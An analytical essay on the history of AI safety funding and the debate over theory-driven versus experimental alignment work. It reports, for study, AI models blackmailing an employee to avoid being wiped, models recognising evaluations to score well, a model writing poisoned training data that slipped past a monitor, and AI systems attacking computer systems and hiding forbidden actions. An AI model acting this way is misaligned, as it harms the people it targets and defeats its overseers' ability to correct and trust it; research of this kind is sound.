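This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in step with the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, and larger claims would deserve more money. The second is the bell curve, which treats enormous successes as practically impossible from the start. A donor who thinks that a few projects in history have done thousands of times more good than the average would start from a different curve and discount large claims less. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the model, and wrote that he would probably go on objecting even if the model turned out to be flawed.

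Nick Beckstead, who later investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy, had raised a different objection in the 2010 comments. In some American states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody would call voting in an important election a mugging. A 1 in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save seven lives on average, counting only people already alive. Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. He objected to investing when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead answered that a person can be unable to name a probability and still be confident that it exceeds one in a million. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put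 the Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

The Institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they agreed with him in rejecting the argument from tiny chances, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that they considered the probability of a large impact "not tiny". Karnofsky's mathematics therefore counts more against some of the Institute's donors than against the Institute, but the Institute still had to show that its chances were as good as it believed.

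### A friendly goal that nobody can test

In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong. The detailed arguments were his own, but the other staff at GiveWell agreed that it should not recommend the Institute.

Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had designed an AGI and written a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90 percent if somebody then switched the machine on. The proof might contain a mistake, as security proofs in cryptography still do after decades of practice. The formal definition of safety might be wrong. Even if the goal was right, the machine's picture of the world might have a flaw that appeared only after the machine had changed its surroundings. By the Institute's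 own reasoning, a small error in any of these places could be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying objection was that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way.

Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) accepted nearly all of this and added more ways the effort could fail. For example, perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build a friendly AI when they could build one that made them ruler of the universe. But Muehlhauser believed that an unfriendly AI was almost certain without such an effort, so even poor odds were an improvement. If both men were right, friendly AI theory was unlikely to succeed, but a donor should still fund it unless there was a better option, and Karnofsky thought there was.

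### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", which he modeled on Google Maps. The program scores routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the calculation to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in almost any software, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default. Such a tool could help researchers test a goal before they gave it to an agent, and might make all earlier work on friendliness unnecessary. Since the Institute seemed to assume that an AGI must be an agent, he feared that its influence would, if anything, increase the danger.

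Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought the idea sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. A real planner cannot check every possible action, so it needs clever ways to search. Computer scientists needed 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A machine that could outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

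A tool AI would also have to explain its plans. A chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read. The designers might therefore tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand, but this instruction can go wrong too. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that if it tells him he will certainly die soon, he will end his own life. That would remove the disease at no cost, so the machine, which does nothing except display text, gives this answer the best score. Yudkowsky concluded that designing a safe tool would require much the same experts as designing a safe agent, and these were the people the Institute wanted to recruit.

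His other point was that most software acts without human approval, because approval is slow and often adds little. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, for example, and trading programs buy shares. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. In 2011, Tallinn had described the simplest way to build one from a tool, which was to write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool and carries out its answers. Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to one's car in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

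That reply is much less convincing now. A large language model only produces text, but developers now routinely place one inside a loop. A simple program gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and asks for the next step. This is very close to Tallinn's master program, and businesses find it easy and tempting. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that succeeded Open Philanthropy, names the rise of "agentic coding" as one reason to expect transformative AI sooner. It also mentions an independent investigation into an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

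Karnofsky was right that a system can give advice without acting on it. The same language model can suggest a command to a programmer or run the command itself, depending on the software around it. He also considered that people might build agents to gain power. He argued that anyone so reckless would ignore friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures against unsafe agents. This argument still seems reasonable, although it applies less well to ordinary companies that want both agents and safety.

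Karnofsky imagined that such systems would use a readable list of options and scores, and Yudkowsky imagined an explicit rule for choosing among answers. Neither foresaw that developers would instead build language models by training networks whose workings they only partly understand. Using a language model as a tool keeps a person in charge of the final step, but it does not provide the clear view of the model's reasoning that Karnofsky was counting on.

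### How many things have to be true

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's work would matter only if a long list of guesses proved correct. AGI would have to arrive in a sudden jump, before lesser AI had transformed the world and the tools for studying the problem. It would have to pursue an explicit goal. A theory written decades earlier would have to fit its design. If these three guesses were independent and each had an even chance of being correct, the chance of all three being correct would be one in eight. Karnofsky did not make this calculation, but he thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He noted that programmers often judge a program's intelligence by how helpful it is, so they might make an AI friendly in the course of making it intelligent.

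Muehlhauser replied with an argument that needs fewer assumptions: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do things people like, people can improve the odds that they do, and this work should start now because it may take a long time. The argument doesn't require a hard takeoff, though the change could still be quick, because by the time somebody writes the software for general intelligence there may be enough computers to run ten billion copies of it. He also denied that a friendly AI team would cling to one theory for 30 years. Its members would be experts on the whole problem, and their job would include judging which research was likely to stay relevant.

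This is a good case for paying somebody to work on AI safety, but a weaker one for paying the Institute to work on the mathematics of ideal agents, which was what Karnofsky doubted. Defining the team's job so broadly also made it harder to tell whether the team was doing it well.

### The Institute's record

The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Karnofsky had found no clear answers to his objections in the Institute's enormous output. It had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational but had not achieved what he would expect of such people. They spent much of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books. In 2009 thieves had taken $118,803 from the Institute, 22 percent of that year's budget.

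Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. Two former employees had stolen from the Institute, which had won judgments against both, recovered several thousand dollars and tightened its controls. He defended the blog posts and books as preparation, because the Institute first had to attract the few million dollars a year and the exceptional mathematicians that a friendly AI team would need. He also pointed out that a group making 30-year forecasts cannot easily get quick feedback.

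Karnofsky wanted donors who cared about human extinction to remain committed to the cause. He suggested that they put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later, and announce that it was for reducing such risks. This would give the Institute a reason to improve and make money available to a better group if one appeared. Muehlhauser thought it easier to reform the Institute than to build a new organisation with the same supporters and experience. He wrote that improvements were under way and that they cost money.

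Funders who wait for results must deal with a problem Goertzel had described, that a project needs money to produce the evidence that would attract money. Karnofsky's standard partly avoided this problem because giving critics clear answers costs far less than building a working AGI. He also acknowledged that the case for giving the Institute some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

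### Five papers and $500,000

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its main causes, partly because of its conversations with the Institute, by then called MIRI. But Karnofsky had opened the October 2013 discussion with MIRI by saying that he and two colleagues often told one another that its strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why.

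To find out, Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers or results that MIRI submitted from the previous 18 months, chosen partly to show what MIRI's newer staff could do. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, split up the four written papers so that each had two readers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions on the same papers. Only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

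The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that reason about programs like themselves, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers seemed to think that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce the same body of work in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. This looks like the more damaging of their judgements, because ten years later deep learning leads the field and many experts think such AI could be a few years away.

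MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for the long discussions they would need. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research. But the need for such discussions also left donors with almost no way to check the work, which had bothered Karnofsky in 2012.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and published its reasons. It was unsure of its own assessment, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving an AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. It thought a grant might bring more technical people into the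 field, and it felt it owed MIRI something for the considerable time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It expected to stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

MIRI had therefore won over its best-known sceptic without producing the technical results he had asked for. The main change was that Open Philanthropy now considered the cause outstanding, found few people working on it, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to it.

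### Dewey's 10 percent and the larger grants

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) doubted that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build an AI that does what they intend. He gave it a 20 percent chance if the theory reached maturity and researchers did little else on alignment, and about 10 percent after allowing for other alignment work.

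He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, had helped anyone predict or fix the faults of a real AI system. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's work, even among those who took the risks seriously. He considered whether they had overlooked good work because MIRI was outside academia, as he believed most philosophers had overlooked its decision theory. But he had spoken to a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely and thought well of it, and he had no similar support for the rest of MIRI's work. He saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. This suited existing methods and did not require researchers to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

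Nate Soares, replying for MIRI in the comments, feared early design choices that look minor but cause trouble for decades. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security holes. Soares did not expect an AGI to be free of bugs or literally proved safe. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's proposals for learning from people looked better than MIRI's only because they had faced less criticism. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise in MIRI's approach.

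Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the theory, because other donors were likely to neglect it and a 10 percent chance of significant help was worth some money. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. This reasoning has the same form as the "even a chance" argument that Karnofsky had rejected, but 10 percent is not a tiny chance, and Dewey had spent a great deal of time estimating it.

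In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher regarded in the field as outstanding. No one with comparable standing and an interest in safety had been so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in AI safety by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a firmer case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution it had ever received.

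Open Philanthropy's move away from its sceptical position because of one favourable review seems odd, particularly as the reviewer was anonymous and outsiders could not question him. It makes more sense if Open Philanthropy had been waiting for any sign that a first-rate researcher outside MIRI's circle could see value in the work. One such researcher's approval is reasonable evidence that the theory is not nonsense, though it does little to show that the theory will succeed.

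Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2.65 million over two years, an amount based on a committee's combined judgements. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant yet, $7.7 million over two years. Counting money still to come from the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy was covering about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. The four grants total $14.6 million.

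The largest of these grants is the hardest to reconcile with the 2012 standard. MIRI was by then keeping most of its new results private, and eight months later it reported that its main line of work had been disappointing. Open Philanthropy may have known more than the public did, but a donor who relied on published results would have had good reason to withhold money.

### Where safety money goes now

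Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Rough estimates for other funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026, suggest that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, so its judgement matters more than that of all the other funders combined.

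| Funder | Amount | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Recent ones include $160 million to a single new organisation |
| Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | £27 million in its first round | Over 60, of up to £1 million each |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025; $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | 89 in 2025 |

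Coefficient Giving says it looks for the most important and neglected problems and gives generously to teams it believes in. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for "rigorous alignment research" under Geoffrey Irving. In 2016, Open Philanthropy consulted a dozen reviewers over $500,000. Irving and Tsimerman have strong personal records, but their organisations have none yet, so these grants rely on confidence in the two men.

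Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and grow. If that is right, waiting does more harm now than it did in 2012. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, has moved further from Karnofsky's old position and is much closer to Legg's plan. When it announced its Transformative AI Fund, it said it expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

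The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky he wanted research on safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it misbehaved. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities now include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws, data-centre certification and off-switches, as well as more constructive projects such as safety specifications. A theorist applying to the fund therefore competes with people working on law and policy.

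The Alignment Project pays for research more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in 2025 and accepts researchers from any discipline. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied and about one in 13 succeeded. The winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One is LawZero, whose "Scientist AI" is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, so a development of Karnofsky's tool AI idea still receives public funding.

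None of the three funders appears to publish the share of its money that goes to theory, and the labels make it hard to work out. Tsimerman's $10 million is about 1 percent of a billion-dollar year. If all of Resolution's grant also counts as theory, the figure rises to 17 percent, but "rigorous" research can consist of experiments as well as proofs. Other grants could raise it further. Even $10 million is more than five times what MIRI expected to spend in 2016, so theorists may well have more money than they ever had when Karnofsky was deciding whether to fund them, even if their share of the total is small.

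## Whether safety is learned from theory or from working systems

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody in 2010 knew how to make an AGI safe, but disagreed about how people would find out. If the knowledge comes mainly from building and watching limited systems, donors should fund those systems first. If those systems can't reveal the worst dangers, someone has to work out how to make an AGI safe in advance, and funding the building of systems leaves less time to do it.

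### What each side predicted

In his 2010 essay for IEET, Goertzel proposed that researchers first build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would then combine the results with conceptual work to develop a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Humanity would use that theory to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an AGI Nanny.

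He doubted that theory alone could do this. He argued that people grasp values mostly through practice, empathy and memories of particular events, and much less through explicit statements. So he wanted to teach an AGI its values, though he admitted that the results of teaching are hard to guarantee.

The plan assumes that early AGIs will be weak enough to study safely and that the lessons will still hold for much stronger ones. Yudkowsky mainly disputes the second assumption. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill everyone. But he argues that the first system strong enough to do so has to work on the first attempt, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake. Some problems, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn, may not appear in weaker systems, and others may return after a fix seemed to work.

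Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems would appear late. He expected one of them, an AI that pretends to be better behaved than it is to fool its programmers, to appear at the superintelligent level. If that timing is about average, around half of the other problems will appear even later. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems in a laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly which ones were coming, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that also worked on the real problems.

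Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so by this time he was not asking for proof of safety. His dispute with Goertzel is therefore about how much of what people learn from a weak system still applies to a strong one.

One of Yudkowsky's own comparisons partly favours Goertzel. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, to pass signals between layers. Researchers later adopted a much simpler function that worked far better. Yudkowsky thinks that safe AI needs similarly simple ideas and that people will not find them in time. But researchers relied largely on training networks with the simpler function to establish that it was better.

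### What a thousand successful trials can show

Yudkowsky had explained his distrust of testing in the October 2013 strategy discussion between MIRI and three visitors: Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents never change, and every draw is good, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, agrees. With no failures in n trials, it puts the chance of failure on the next one at

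1 / (n + 2) = 1 / 1,002.

The formula holds only if the next trial is like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky objected that it would not be, because a superintelligence would be in a new situation, with options that no test had given it. He doubted that statistical testing could justify even 90 percent confidence in such a system.

Steinhardt found it implausible that a system could choose well 10,000 times and then suddenly do something terrible. He said that the brain makes hardly any decision in a single place and keeps working after losing a part. He also argued that a machine that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would work badly as well as being unsafe, so its makers would have to fix it anyway. Yudkowsky answered that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved in, for example when people have access to high-fructose corn syrup.

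Both are partly right. Developers have a commercial reason to remove faults that make a system useless, and doing so should remove some dangerous faults too. They have much less commercial reason to remove a fault that leaves the system highly competent at something nobody wanted.

Even at MIRI, nobody was proposing to rely on proof alone. Amodei asked whether a neural network for vision would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include one in a friendly AI, since it would only supply information. He wanted more rigour in the parts that choose actions or change the system's own code. Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a probe to Mars, for which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add backup hardware.

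### Wang, Hibbard and Legg

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) is a debate over whether anyone could make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thought nobody could. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that adapts this way derives new goals from its experience, and these may not follow from the goals its designers gave it. Its morals would therefore depend mainly on its education, and researchers would learn how to educate it mostly by working with "baby AGIs". He compared designers to parents, who cannot be required to have only babies who will never become criminals.

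Wang's view is close to Goertzel's but less hopeful, because he did not think education could guarantee safety either. Even an AI with good goals might do damage out of ignorance in a new situation, and people rarely agree on what the goals should be.

Muehlhauser replied that experience would change an AGI's intermediate goals, but an advanced AGI would have reason to protect its final goals. He added that much safety work, such as finding out what people want, did not require an AGI. He also asked whether more research always leads to more safety, citing experiments that made a bird flu virus more dangerous. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

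One reader accepted Wang's comparison between making an AGI safe and bringing up a child, but concluded that building an AGI sounds irresponsible. People are terrible at educating children, the reader wrote, and children at least have predictable drives and physical limits. Wang's argument counts against funding friendly AI theory, but it is not a reason to fund AGI.

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, worked on the mathematics of AI goals but expected machines to learn human values from people instead of from a written definition. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs that used those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real language did better. He thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity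 could also learn what people value. He worried more that it would learn the values of a few rich and powerful people and dominate everyone else for their benefit.

Muehlhauser objected that being able to learn human values does not give a machine any motive to act on them. He compared the task to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard's comparison has held up well, because language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. Legg (2023), by then at Google DeepMind, relied on this in *System Two Safety*, a talk on how to build a safe AGI. He argued that a safe AGI needs a good model of the world, reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. The first two are capabilities, so a safe system has to be very capable. He thought the third "isn't too hard" if people want fairly normal human ethics, because a capable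 model will already understand them. If Legg is right, a theorist without capable systems is missing most of what a safe design needs. But his plan still requires the system to act on the values it understands, and experiments have shown that this step can fail.

### What experiments have taught

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models blackmailed him. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because being wiped would end its ability to pursue its goal.

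The model could tell that its action was wrong but took it anyway, as Muehlhauser had warned, and it gave the reason that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. Theorists had described this failure years before any machine was capable of it.

They had not described how to cure it in a large neural network. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's older models. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different examples and measured again. Amounts of text below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

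| Added training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, and examples that included reasons helped much more. In the most efficient training, which barely resembled the test, a person describes a difficult ethical choice and the AI only gives advice. This worked as well as 28 times as much text about an AI in trouble. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was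 19 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. They concluded that the original failure came mostly from a gap in training. Nearly all the safety examples had been ordinary chats, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on patterns from the general text it was trained on, probably including science fiction about bad AIs.

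These results fit the view of Goertzel and Wang, who expected people to learn how to teach an AI by trying. It is hard to see how anyone could have derived the results from a theory of ideal agents.

Experiments have also revealed an unexpected danger, that narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Of the studies that Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, many used openly bad training, such as practice in writing insecure code, but one used only a set of harmless-looking biographical facts. The team then tested whether screening would catch harmful training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would corrupt a small research model, and let it practise against a monitor like those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.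 Training on stories can therefore make a model worse as well as better, and the monitor could not reliably distinguish harmful stories from helpful ones.

The order of training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. Wang had predicted something similar, saying that one design could develop very different goals from different experience.

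### Why the lessons may not carry over

A good test score can be misleading. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test, its score improved but its results in a separate, broader audit did not. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

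According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being evaluated, which gave it an advantage.

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 60 percent chance of being safe, a 30 percent chance of being openly unsafe and failing one test in 100, and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe but recognising every test and behaving well in it. The model then passes 1,000 tests. An openly unsafe model would do so with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the developer can practically rule that out. A model of either other kind would pass every test, so those two possibilities stay in a ratio of 6 to 1. The developer's confidence that the model is safe rises to 86 percent, but the chance of a disguised problem also rises, from 10 to 14 percent, and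 more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

Researchers can look for disguised problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a network's internal activity directly.

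Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported more encouraging results seven months earlier, but the two accounts are compatible, since they had found a few methods that generalized well after others that did not. They also noticed that Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character.

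They were themselves cautious about stronger models. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they had no systematic evidence on how the methods would scale. A stronger model may recognise more tests and reveal less of its reasoning. It will also have options that its predecessors lacked, so good behaviour when limited to their options may be weak evidence of how it will behave when it has more.

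Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some evidence on the other side in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at its scores and tried again. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

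*Alignment is not solved* is optimistic about such progress. It argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too, and that such a researcher is now in sight. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic. But the agents that Chen and colleagues built had a public test for every failure they worked on. Yudkowsky worries about failures that nobody has thought of, and nobody can write tests for those in advance.

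Some of the people who run these experiments share his worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) remains very worried about future models, though he considers most current ones pretty well aligned. He would probably choose the ideals that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of an average person.

Yudkowsky's estimate of when problems would appear now looks partly wrong, which helps the experimenters' case. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Cover-ups are at least a crude form of the deception Yudkowsky expected from a superintelligence, and they have appeared early enough to study. But if deception still falls around the middle of the order in which problems appear, as he assumed, half of the problems are yet to come.

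### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks to try, while a proof can cover infinitely many at once. For this reason the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for a new attempt at mathematical safety. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the plan in a document first published in February 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wants to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within limits that people have agreed on. It needs three things:

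- a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act
- a specification, which states in the terms of that model what must not happen, or how unlikely it must be
- a proof that the AI will meet the specification, in a form that a simple program can check.

AI systems would help write the model and the specification, and human experts would audit both. Other AI systems would search for the proof and train a controller simple enough to prove things about.

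As a toy example, suppose that the charge of a large grid battery must stay between 20 and 80 percent. In the model, supply and demand can move the charge up or down by at most 5 points a minute. The controller adds 5 points a minute when the charge is below 50 and removes 5 when it is 50 or more. If the charge starts a minute between 20 and 50, it can rise by up to 10 points but cannot fall, so it stays between 20 and 60. If it starts between 50 and 80, it can fall by up to 10 points but cannot rise, so it stays between 40 and 80. Either way, the charge is within the limits when the next minute begins, and the same argument applies. This short proof covers every pattern of demand the model allows, for as long as the battery runs.

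The proof covers only the patterns included in the model. If a heatwave drains 15 points in a minute, a battery at 20 percent drops to 10 even with the controller running. The proof is still correct, but the model assumed milder conditions.

Dalrymple plans to start with areas that already have mathematical models, such as electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks. Unlike friendly AI theory, the gatekeeper does not depend on knowing the goals of the AI inside it. Its purpose is also more limited. In an interview quoted in Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Dalrymple said he was aiming at a "critical period in the middle", when AI is too powerful to release but not too intelligent to contain.

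The programme has £59 million. In August 2025, it brought 50 software engineers and specialists in category theory to a meeting in Bristol, where one group demonstrated software for building the models. The mathematician John Baez, whose work influenced some of the methods, chose not to take part and watched with "profoundly mixed emotions". He had developed mathematics for modelling epidemics and could not control how others used it. Time may be a bigger difficulty, because Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and companies that his approach could make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years, which is slow if transformative AI is only a few years away.

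### What cheap proofs change

The plan would once have needed an impossible amount of expert labour, because writing proofs that a computer can check was slow. AI now does much of this writing, as GPT-6 Astra did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

A proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules, so people can use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Yudkowsky made this point in 2013, saying he would not care what produced a proof as long as it was not a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement. If AI can produce proofs quickly, engineers can also revise their models more easily. If they find that the battery model ignores heatwaves, they can correct it, ask for a new controller and soon have a new proof, where a human team might have needed months.

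The hard part is then deciding what to prove. A controller could keep the battery's charge at exactly 50 percent by disconnecting every customer, and a checker would accept the proof. Engineers can add a condition that customers must receive power, but the AI may find another loophole, as Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump did when a man wanted his mother out of the fire. The better the AI is at searching, the more loopholes it can find. Grid engineers know from long experience which conditions to write down, but nobody has a similar list for general-purpose AI, so Goertzel's objection that people cannot define "safety" mathematically still applies to it.

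A checker also cannot tell whether the model matches the world. People have to find that out by taking measurements and by running systems to see where the predictions fail. ARIA seems to have learned this early. After experts commented on the first version of the plan, ARIA moved the call for practical applications from last place to second so that the people who would use the tools could influence the theory.

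### Evidence that would favour each side

Fixes that keep working on later models would best support Goertzel's side. Researchers could choose a training method on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next two or three. If those models behaved well in real use as well as in tests, that would be good evidence that lessons from one generation carry over to later ones. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also predicted the new failures in writing and missed very few.

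Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if a serious failure appeared suddenly in a strong model and researchers who went back to look found no trace of it in weaker ones. It would also be stronger if the gap between test scores and real incidents widened, or if fixes stopped working whenever a model gained a new ability.

The mathematical approach would gain support if a gatekeeper ran part of a real grid better than existing methods while outside experts tried and failed to find a harmful action that its specification allowed. Success in a less orderly area, such as medicine or office work, would be much stronger evidence. If every new area took years to specify, even easily produced proofs would make little difference to general-purpose AI.

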